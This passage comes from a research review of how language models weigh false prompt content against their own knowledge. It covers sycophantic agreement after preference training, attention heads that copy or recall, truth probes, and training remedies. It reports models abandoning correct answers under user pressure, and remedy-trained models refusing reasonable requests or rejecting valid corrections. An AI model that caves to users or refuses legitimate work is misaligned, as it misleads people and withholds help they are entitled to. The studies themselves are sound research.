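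On this reading, a tuned model's resistance to a bare falsehood depends on the prompt. The model resists when the prompt leaves the matter open or asks for a judgment, and uses the falsehood when it looks like material for an answer. This can't be the full explanation, because the tuned Qwen3 models also faced yes-or-no questions and still had high acceptance rates. An easy test would be to put Pandere and colleagues' 764 Llama prompts into the official chat template, as a statement followed by a question. If the tuned model then followed most of the falsehoods, format would explain much of the gap between the small models and the large ones.

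### Following one model through its training

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Tülu-3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that every model answered correctly, so each version was tested on the same known facts. After the model answered, a user challenged it. Eleven of the challenges named no alternative ("Are you sure?"), and six named a wrong option ("But isn't the answer B?"). The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave up its correct answer.

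| Model | Challenge | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | No alternative | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Wrong option named | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B | No alternative | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu-3-8B | Wrong option named | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

DPO made OLMo more than twice as likely to give way when the user challenged its answer without naming an alternative, but it made Tülu less likely to do so. Preference training therefore has no consistent effect even on this narrow behaviour. Challenges that name a wrong option are closer to this report's definition of acceptance because they put a specific falsehood in the prompt. Neither model gave way to these more often after DPO, though OLMo's rate had little room to increase because it was already 97.5%.

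Blank and colleagues traced OLMo's increase to the models that wrote its preference data. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives way to challenges that offer no alternative about 22 times as often as the smaller one, and OLMo learned this tendency. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 38.1% (35% in the paper's main text). Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

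A language model judged every pair in the preference data and found that the preferred and rejected answers endorsed the user's views about equally. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had attributed sycophancy to higher rewards for agreeing replies, but here a model became more compliant without any visible incentive to agree. Preference training can evidently pass on a tendency that does not show up in individual examples.

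Blank and colleagues also retrained the supervised version of Tülu on answers from the same two Qwen models. The retrained model abandoned its answer more often when a challenge offered no alternative (27.0%, up from 11.4%), but adopted a wrong option less often when the challenge named one (59.7%, down from 71.4%). Tests that only ask "Are you sure?" are therefore a poor guide to how readily a model accepts misinformation.

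Blank and colleagues did not test the base models, so their results don't show what supervised fine-tuning did. In OLMo-2-7B, most of the improvement in recalling information from the prompt came during supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced the number of failures only from 58 to 49, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 48. Wangsajaya and colleagues did use conflicting contexts, and found that Llama-3.2-1B followed them about equally often throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In a version of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning on code, accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps in one setting.

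### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The models needed to test this are already public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, including the base model, versions from each stage of two tuning sequences, and six made by reinforcement learning directly on the base model. However, the supervised stage of the ordinary assistant starts from a model already trained to reason at length, so comparing the model after that stage with the base model would also measure the effect of the earlier training.

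Tülu 3 would be a better starting point for this question because it was built on Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that gave opposite results in two of the studies. Testing that base model and Tülu's three later versions could show at which training stage acceptance changes, and under which prompts.

The experiment should use only facts that all four versions know. Blank and colleagues' method of keeping only the questions that every model answers correctly would work, although it favours easy questions. All 49 of their models answered correctly on only 1,032 of the 14,042 questions. With four versions, more questions would remain, and researchers could sort them by how strongly each model prefers the right answer.

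For each fact, they would then vary three things:

- the falsehood: one sentence, or a coherent passage that mentions the false answer equally often
- its position: plain text without roles, the user's turn, or the assistant's turn
- the instruction: none, "based on the document", or "use your own knowledge".

That makes 18 prompts per fact, or 72,000 answers for 1,000 facts and four models. Every version should also get the role prompts with the same improvised labels, since the base model has no template of its own. Repeating the tuned models' tests with their official template would show how much the template adds.

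To make results easier to compare, studies should report the odds of the false answer against the true one, which would show changes even when nearly every answer is false. They should also score the same two answers under every version of a model, so that a base model's failure to answer in the right format doesn't look like resistance. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies a similar method to summaries, generating a set with the final model and then measuring how strongly the base model and each later version prefer the faithful ones.

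The four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Tuning teaches trust in the user | Acceptance rises in the user's turn more than in the assistant's, whatever the instruction |
| Preference training rewards agreement | Acceptance rises at the DPO stage, most of all when the user endorses the falsehood |
| The training data sets the balance | Acceptance changes during supervised fine-tuning, and removing examples answerable without the document changes the result |
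| Models do what the wording asks | Acceptance rises with "based on the document" and falls with "use your own knowledge", increasingly so after tuning |

To test the preference explanation, researchers would need extra prompts in which the user says the document is right. To test the training-data explanation, they would have to repeat the supervised stage on a filtered dataset. That takes much more compute than running the released models, but it is possible because Tülu's training data are public.

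The experiment also needs true documents that correct a model's mistakes. If tuning made models equally less likely to accept false sentences and true corrections, it would have made them more stubborn without making them better at telling the two apart. If it made them use both more, the more natural explanation would be that they had become better readers or more obedient, rather than more credulous. None of the comparisons between base and tuned models described here included such corrections, so they can't show whether tuning improved the models' judgment, even where the direction of the change is clear.

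## What happens inside the model when it accepts a falsehood

Comparing answers, however carefully, cannot show how a model arrives at them. Some researchers have therefore examined the computation itself.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. The model predicts the next token from the activations of the last one. Within a layer, the feed-forward part works on one token at a time, while attention heads carry information between tokens. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, has 1,200 of these heads. For the last token, a head computes

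output = Σ aⱼ W xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activations of token j, aⱼ is the attention weight that the head gives this token, and the matrix W determines what the head passes on. The head's output then becomes part of the last token's activations.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J handle prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only questions the models could answer correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time to trace the source of an answer.

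In the early and middle layers, the last token picks up what the question asks, and in the later layers it picks up the answer. In those later layers, "France" in the false sentence helps the model recall Paris, while "Rome" hinders it. When GPT-2 XL was going to answer from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made the remembered answer more likely, and blocking attention to "France" made it less likely.

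Jin and colleagues found that some attention heads in late layers mainly promoted the remembered answer, while others mainly promoted the answer in the prompt. They call these memory heads and context heads. Switching off context heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models. Switching off memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The researchers chose the heads using questions about capitals, and switching off the same heads had less effect on other facts. In GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from memory rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages.

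GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time when a true sentence about the capital came before the false one, but it mostly copied that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. When passages conflict, a model that gives the answer matching its memory may therefore still be copying it from the prompt.

### Heads that do both

The division into two kinds of head is too simple, because the same head can make a false answer less likely with one prompt and more likely with another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested six base models on single false sentences and on coherent passages. When the prompt contained one false sentence, removing any one of four heads they examined in Gemma-2B made the false answer 11 to 18 percentage points more likely. With a coherent passage, removing two of these heads still made the false answer more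 likely, but removing the other two made it less likely, by 13 and 17 points.

The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. With a coherent false passage, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers removed the head whose removal helped most and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but was only 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Changing an early head changes the input to later heads, and therefore what they do.

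Li and colleagues use a tiny two-layer model to show how one head can acquire both functions. The model has to learn two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and repeating the word that followed an earlier cue. A single head in the second layer can handle both. If a prompt sets the tasks against each other, the model gives the remembered answer when

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄.

C₁ and C₂ determine how strongly the head attends to the prompt's answer and to the subject. C₃ measures how strongly it copies a word it attends to, and C₄ measures how strongly it recalls the fact linked to the subject. The researchers prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified setting. Conflict then arises because copying and recall, both useful skills, share the same weights, even if the model was never trained to trust anyone. This fits the finding that base models already accept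 false context.

### The same heads before and after tuning

Pandere and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning builds a new circuit for these conflicts or adjusts the old one. They scored each head by how far a small change in its output moved the model between the two answers. For each of three models, they then listed the most important heads in the base and tuned versions and measured the overlap, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine heads have an overlap of 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82.

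The average overlap between the ten most important heads in the base and tuned models was 0.74 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.60 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.82 for Gemma-3-4B. Random lists of ten would rarely exceed 0.05. The researchers had set 0.6 as the threshold for saying that tuning kept the circuit, so Qwen's average is borderline. With coherent passages, however, Qwen's top ten heads were identical before and after tuning, and the other two models each kept eight of ten. Only two or three heads per model switched between favouring memory and favouring the prompt.

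To test whether these heads cause the behaviour, the researchers suppressed the five most important context heads, the five most important memory heads, or five random heads from the same half of the network. The table shows the change in how often each model followed a false sentence, in percentage points. "Share of original rate removed" is the drop from suppressing context heads divided by the model's original rate.

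| Model | Five context heads | Share of original rate removed | Five memory heads | Five random heads, average for the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | −31 | 46% | +8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | −10 | 38% | +4 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | −41 | 64% | +20 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | −12 | 55% | +15 | +2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, base | −83 | 95% | +10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, tuned | −34 | 92% | +25 | 0 |

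The drops are smaller in the tuned models mainly because those models followed false sentences less often to begin with. The drops are similar as a share of each model's original rate, which is good evidence that the same heads matter before and after tuning.

The researchers also amplified the heads and used a second method to suppress them. Context reliance moved in the predicted direction in all 36 combinations of model and intervention. These tests reuse the same heads and the same three pairs of models, so they provide far fewer than 36 independent confirmations, but the comparison with random heads shows that the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

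Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights the circuit, but their evidence that the heads stay the same is stronger than their evidence that reweighting them changed the behaviour. Tuning might instead have changed the behaviour by altering what earlier layers send to these heads. A direct test would set the heads in a tuned model back to their strength in the base model, then check whether the tuned model followed false sentences as often as the base model did.

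The connections between components changed more than the heads did. The overlap among the 50 most important connections was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. The researchers could measure this only for one-sentence falsehoods, because their method could not align the longer passages. All the models were small and every answer was a single token, so the circuit could differ in large assistants or for longer answers. Because the prompts had no chat roles, the experiment could not test for trust in the user.

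### Do tuned models attend more to the user?

Han and colleagues proposed that tuned models give more attention to the user's turn, but they inferred this from the models' answers. The only direct measurement, in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, suggests the opposite. Adding the chat template reduced attention to the user's tokens in every tuned model tested.

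That measurement is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it first appears. It compared tuned models with and without the template, but did not compare them with their base versions. It also covered only one head per model, the one that attended most to the user's text when the template was absent. A head picked for its high attention in one condition will tend to have lower attention in the other, even if the model's total attention to the user's text is unchanged.

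An increase in attention would not have proved the conjecture either, because a head's effect also depends on what it passes on from the token it attends to. The following example uses the two-layer model from Li and colleagues with invented numbers. If C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 1, the head gives about 73% of its attention to "Virginia" in the prompt and 27% to the subject of the question (ignoring all other words). If copying has strength 1 and recall has strength 4, the score for Virginia is 7.39 × 1 = 7.39 and the score for Delaware is 2.72 × 4 = 10.87. The model therefore answers "Delaware" although most of the head's attention is on "Virginia".

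The experiment with France and Rome shows the same problem in a real model. Both words were in the false sentence, but attention to one supported the falsehood and attention to the other supported the truth. Adding up attention across the whole user turn would combine these opposite effects. Increasing attention to the user's text also had little effect on reading comprehension. In one test from *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, one Llama 2 model's score rose from 18.6 to 19.0 and another's stayed at 22.2.

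The conjecture about attention is therefore unsupported, although nobody has properly tested it. It was prompted by the finding that tuning increased the influence of a false paragraph in the user's turn relative to one in the assistant's, and that finding still stands. To explain it, researchers would have to block or replace the information coming from each turn, in both base and tuned models, and see how the answer changes.

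### Is the truth still available?

Reading a prompt does not change a model's weights, so a model that answers "Virginia" after reading the Jamestown paragraph still has the knowledge that Delaware came first. It may only be following the task wording, in which case its activations should still mark Delaware as the true answer. If the paragraph has instead changed what the model treats as true, its activations should mark Virginia. Or the model may never retrieve Delaware, because the prompt has already supplied an answer.

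Steering experiments, which alter activations while the model runs, show that a model that accepts a falsehood can still be made to give the true answer. Li and colleagues ran each prompt twice. They saved the outputs of a few selected attention heads from the first run, then added or subtracted scaled copies of them during the second. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, this raised average accuracy over six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4% in Gemma-2B and from 0.2% to 83.0% in Llama-2-7B. Both figures are close to the models' accuracy with no false passage (78.1% and 82.5%).

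So the right answer can still be recovered after the model reads a persuasive passage, as one would expect if the model were only reporting the document's claims. But the intervention may instead have caused the model to retrieve an answer that it had not retrieved on the first run. The result rules out lasting damage to the model's knowledge, which nobody expected, but leaves the other possibilities open.

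### How a stated opinion redirects the answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the correct answer in models' intermediate layers. They put a user's wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before exam questions, and seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In two of the models, they then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer's activations to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

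In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the early layers. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion; otherwise, the user's answer did. When the user had given an opinion, the correct answer was not strongly preferred at any layer. This counts against the simple explanation that the model first computes the correct answer and then replaces it to agree with the user. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar pattern for false statements in 31 models, where the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

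Wang, Li and colleagues also replaced Llama's activations at layer 32 with those from a run without the opinion, which reduced agreement by 36%. But layer 32 is the model's last, so the replacement came after nearly all of the computation and reveals little about how the wrong answer arose.

The logit lens can miss information that is not yet in the form of an answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced activations one layer at a time in three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used questions that a model answered correctly when asked alone but wrongly after the user stated an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the last token's activations at around layer 12, before the model selected an answer at layer 17 and beyond.

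In Llama, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Suppressing these heads removed most of the model's agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads were not simply copying a word.

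The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to detect particular information in a model's activations. The later heads that select the answer strongly encoded the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, but the user's wrong answer when the user gave one. In these heads, at least, the opinion had changed the search for the answer, which is closer to a changed judgment, or a failure to retrieve the truth, than to finding the right answer and withholding it.

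The results differed when the user objected without naming an alternative ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Only four of the ten most important heads were the same, and several of the others strongly encoded the correct answer just before the model changed its answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer. If so, the model changes its answer while the correct one is still active, which looks more like compliance. However, the model had already stated the correct answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads may encode what it said rather than what it treats as true.

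### What probes for truth can show

Some probes seem to show that pressure to accept a wrong answer removes the correct one from a model's activations. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained probes to identify the correct option from a model's activations on ordinary four-option questions, then applied the same probes when the prompt pushed a wrong answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The final-layer probe found the correct option 35.5% of the time when a user asserted a wrong answer, but only 0.5% of the time when a panel of other agents did so through the tool role.

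The probe's score, far below chance, may show only that the model was about to answer wrongly. On the ordinary questions used to train the probe, the correct option was usually also the one the model was about to give, so the probe could have learned to detect either. The model gave in to the panel in 99.75% of cases, so a probe that detected the coming answer would have found the correct option at most 0.25% of the time, almost exactly as observed.

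*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this objection in general terms and supports it with an artificial game. Probes trained only where the model answered truthfully could read the true answer in its middle layers and pointed to the opposite answer only in later ones, so a probe at the end of the network would have missed the true answer. The paper proposes training probes on both truthful and deceptive answers, so that the true answer and the answer the model is about to give no longer always match. Even these probes did not consistently identify actual lies in the game.

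*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested false facts that researchers had either stated in a prompt or taught through further training. On an ordinary truth probe, false claims from the prompt resembled known truths more than known falsehoods, which suggests that the model's beliefs had changed. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and trained a probe to tell them apart. The probe succeeded for most facts and most methods of implanting them, so the model usually retained some trace of the difference. An ordinary probe may partly detect what the prompt treats as true, which may differ from what the model would say if asked to check.

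A model's activations also seem to reflect the conflict between a statement and what the model knows. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compared activations for statements that matched a model's knowledge and statements that contradicted it. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a measure of the difference between the two groups rose unevenly from 0.32 at layer 2 to 0.66 at layer 32. This agrees with the earlier finding by Sutradhar and Roger that words such as "false" became more prominent inside Qwen3-8B when its prompt contained a false fact. But a model can represent a statement as unexpected without representing it as false, and a correct report of Garman's appointment would also be unexpected.

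Other probes predict whether a model will give in, rather than what it treats as true. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes probes that separate replies in which a model abandons a correct answer from those in which it keeps it. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's activations also indicate how strongly it leans towards the user's wrong answer at each step. Both results could hold whether the model was obeying the user, had been persuaded or was unsure.

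Such a tendency is also easier to read than to control. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the signal in the first of these studies was readable in many places, but models could be steered only through a few middle-layer heads. The 2026 paper found no usable direction in either of the two models it tested. It also criticises earlier work for omitting a check against overfitting, which matters when researchers derive a direction from few examples.

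Most of this evidence concerns opinions or short false claims, so it does not settle what happens with a document like the Jamestown paragraph. Researchers could test this by giving a tuned model the paragraph and asking either what the document claims or which state was really first. They would need a probe that could find the true answer whether or not the model was about to state it. If the probe still found Delaware when the model reported the document's claim, obedience would explain that answer. If the model answered the second question wrongly and the probe found Virginia, a changed judgment would explain the error.

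## Can models be trained to reject falsehoods and still accept corrections?

Further training can change how a model handles a conflict between the prompt and its memory. Each training method is based on some idea of what causes the problem, so its results also help to assess the four explanations. Success alone is weak evidence about the cause, and side effects are often more informative, because training with enough examples can teach a model most behaviours, whatever caused the old one.

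Every remedy involves a trade-off between rejecting falsehoods and accepting corrections. A model that always relies on what it learned in training will reject the false Jamestown paragraph, but it will also reject a correct report that Matt Garman, not Andy Jassy, now runs Amazon Web Services.

### Why a remedy needs two scores

As an invented example, suppose researchers test four models on 100 questions each, with a passage accompanying every question. For 50 questions, the model knows the answer and the passage is false. For the other 50, the model has learned a wrong answer and the passage is true.

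| Model | Keeps its right answer | Corrects its wrong answer | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every passage | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Ignores every passage | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| Follows half of them at random | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 100% |
| Judges most of them correctly | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 160% |

A test with only false passages would rank the second model first. It would also show a 100-point gain for a remedy that turned the first model into the second, although neither model can tell a true passage from a false one. The sum would stay at 100%. It rises when a model learns to tell true passages from false ones, but it can also rise because a model reads better and misses fewer true answers.

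*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar pair of scores, one for accuracy when the context is true and one for accuracy when it is false. Both scores count all questions, including those the model can't answer without the context, so the model's own knowledge limits the second score.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fuller test, which would ask a model the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update, too little evidence to decide, or an instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document. Researchers would then report both warranted and unwarranted changes of answer, whereas many studies of remedies still report only one kind.

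### Making models rely more on the prompt

Goyal and colleagues treat reliance on memory as the problem to fix. Their theory implies that training on passages that contradict a model's memory should stop it from drifting back to relying on memory. In one example, the passage gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, and the model has to answer "Chiang Mai". So they added passages with swapped names to two instruction datasets, in amounts equal to about 10% of Alpaca and 1% of TULU.

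On Alpaca, the model followed altered biographies much more often but did no better at ending a famous quotation with the wrong word. On TULU, the smaller addition had little effect, and the model kept relying less on context.

The addition to Alpaca also cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%, even though every SQuAD passage contains the answer. A model that had only learned to follow passages should have done at least as well as before. Goyal and colleagues point out that SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, while the added examples discouraged factual answers. If that is the reason, the model had partly learned to avoid what it remembered rather than to use the passage.

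They also tried updating only the query and key weights, which determine how much attention each token gets, while leaving unchanged the weights they associate with stored facts. The model then relied more on passages about invented events, but not more on altered biographies or quotations, and its scores on standard tests could drop.

*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* describes a more selective remedy, which uses a special token to mark the training requests whose answers depend on the user's text. After training, users can add the token when they want an answer from the text. With the token, SQuAD scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points across all nine combinations of model and dataset. Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT recovered 70% of the hidden sentence's key words, up from 34%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 6.5 to 5.7, though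 six of the nine models improved on that test.

Both remedies assume that training data determines how much a model relies on the prompt versus its memory. The results partly support this, since changing the examples changed the models' behaviour. But swapping names helped only on tasks that resembled the added examples, which suggests that the models learned how to handle one kind of question rather than a general balance between prompt and memory.

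Neither study tested whether its models became worse at rejecting misinformation. Goyal and colleagues' measure of success implies that theirs did, however, since a higher score on the altered biographies means that the model repeated more false claims. The special token at least lets the user choose whether the model should trust a document, but the user must already know whether the document is reliable.

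### Making models resist the user

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* addresses the opposite fault, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Wei and colleagues used 17 public datasets to build true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented user, described as a professor, agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the training answer depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers removed every claim that the model misjudged when it saw no opinion. They reasoned that if a model didn't know whether a claim was true, the training answers would seem to match the user's view at random.

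After 1,000 training steps, the four Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions without a correct answer. The three larger models now rejected the user's false sums almost every time, but the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter model, agreed with all of the false sums. A 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically when the researchers skipped the filter, so the training seems to work only where the model knows the facts.

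The filter also creates a weakness. If the model already knows every answer in training, the user's opinion never helps, and ignoring it does no harm. The harm would appear when the user knows more than the model, a case Wei and colleagues did not test.

They suggest that the original fault arose because instruction data does not distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions. This combines two earlier explanations, trust in the user and training data, and is consistent with the success of the new data.

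Later work often has the same gap. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each plain training question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong option, so the training data never includes a user who is right. The evaluation measures how often the model picks a suggested answer and how accurate it is on unmodified questions. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models more resistant to misleading users while their accuracy stayed about the same. Steady accuracy on ordinary questions suggests that training preserved general ability, but it doesn't show that a model still accepts corrections, because a model that ignored all of them would be just as accurate on those questions.

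Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests about drugs, each paired with a clear refusal. They then tested the models on 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that the training had not covered. GPT-4o mini refused all 100, up from 12, and gave the right reason in 79. Llama refused 99, up from 30, and gave the right reason in 70. Refusals also rose for requests about performers, writers and places with two names.

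The models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed. But when Chen and colleagues made 20 reasonable requests, GPT-4o mini refused 5 (25%) and Llama refused 8 (40%). The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained each refusal. The sample is small, but refusing legitimate requests is still a drawback, and the benchmarks did not detect it.

This remedy is based on the idea that models put helpfulness ahead of accuracy, which fits both the preference and obedience explanations. The effect of training on examples about drugs carried over to writers' pen names, which supports what the two explanations have in common. Those examples cannot have taught the models who wrote under which name, so the models must have had that knowledge already, and the training changed whether they acted on it.

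### What else weakens along with deference

Developers could remove a model's tendency to agree with users without weakening its response to good evidence if the two were separate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this by removing weights instead of training the model. Among the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they looked for those that supported sycophantic replies but mattered little for ordinary ones, and set 1,000 of them to zero.

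The models then gave in to users less often, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their general abilities hardly changed. But no examples of valid corrections had been used to choose the weights, and the models also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when an expert, a reference work or a tool supplied the right one.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, 70% to 85% were the same, so the two behaviours share some weights but far from all. Kumar and Chopra, who altered activations, had also reduced one kind of deference with much less effect on the other.

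The loss of useful corrections is evidence against explanations based on trusting or pleasing the user in particular. It fits better with a general tendency to adopt claims from the prompt, though preference training could still have strengthened that tendency.

Ma, Zou and colleagues looked for the same side effect in trained models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). After a model's first answer, a user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. They measured the yielding rate, which is the share of right answers the model gave up under pressure, and the updating rate, which is the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading the note.

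The researchers used DPO to train four open models to resist pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. A good remedy makes the model yield less to pressure and update more on evidence.

| Questions | Trained against pressure: yielding | Trained against pressure: updating | Trained on both: yielding | Trained on both: updating |
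|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about named things) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (claims to verify) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training models only to resist pressure reduced their acceptance of corrections more than it increased their resistance. On PopQA, the same training improved both, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept corrections improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the seven exceptions involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded to pressure only 17% of the time before training and so had less room to improve.

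*Room to Reconsider* (2026) adds that the size of the trade-off depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. Even a challenge without evidence can lead a model to find its own mistake if the model can reason before it answers.

Ma and colleagues' two scores still don't show whether a model can reject false notes while accepting true ones, because their notes were always true. A model could score perfectly by trusting anything called a reference note and ignoring users' opinions, and it would accept the Jamestown paragraph. Their results do bear on trust in the user. All four untrained models corrected fewer of their errors when the user presented the note's content as a personal opinion. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 54% instead of 61%.

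### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built training data from debates between two small models about trivia questions in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, and the debate branched. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it, so "I disagree" could score well if it led to right answers later. The researchers paired better and worse replies to the same turn and balanced cases where the model should resist with cases where it should change its mind. They then trained models on the pairs with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

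They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of case. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent. The first column shows how often the model adopted misinformation on the Farm questions, and the other columns come from a test with equal numbers of good and bad challenges.

| Training | Farm: adopts the falsehood | Keeps a right answer | Adopts a right answer |
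|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Resistance only | 15.1 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Acceptance only | 85.8 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Both | 22.7 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

The model trained for resistance scored best in the Farm column, but it accepted just 13.7% of good corrections, and some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training improved both scores in the two Llama models. In Mistral-7B, it raised resistance from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered acceptance of right answers from 65.6% to 59.2%.

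The results strongly support the method's assumption that preferences between replies shape how readily a model gives way, since DPO raised or lowered acceptance depending on which replies the pairs favoured. If ordinary preference data favours agreement, training on it would therefore make models give way more readily, but the results don't show that it does favour agreement.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted the decision in about 96% of cases. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This works well for trivia, where a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to recall, but it would probably work less well for news. A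 model whose training data ended before Garman's appointment is likely to find "Andy Jassy" more plausible.

### Rewarding the better source

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering with the help of retrieved documents. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a form of reinforcement learning that trains a model to choose between such documents and its memory. For each question, the model writes some answers without the document and some with it. The method then treats the first group as possible responses to the prompt with the document, and compares all the answers by whether they are correct:

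advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose four answers that use the document are wrong and score 0, while four answers from memory are right and score 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each answer from memory has an advantage of +1, and training makes it more likely even with the false document in context. If the document is right and memory is wrong, the answers from memory get −1. The method multiplies that penalty by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, which adjusts itself during training. On the main dataset, β settled at 0.01 within eight steps, so training barely penalized wrong answers from memory.

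The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. The figures for the untrained model when given a true document were calculated from its published overall accuracies.

| Training | Several conflicting facts: memory right, document false | Several conflicting facts: memory wrong, document true | One fact: memory right, document false | One fact: memory wrong, document true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
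| None | 19.8 | 59.6 | 28.5 | 65.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 72.2 | 62.5 | 72.0 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.6 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 73.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning already improved both scores. It rewarded right answers on an equal mix of true and false documents, with no special protection for memory. This supports at least the practical side of the training-data explanation, which is that a model can learn to tell true documents from false ones to some extent if its training includes both and rewards right answers. Knowledgeable-R1 raised resistance by a further 33 points on the questions with several conflicts, but lowered accepted corrections by 3 points.

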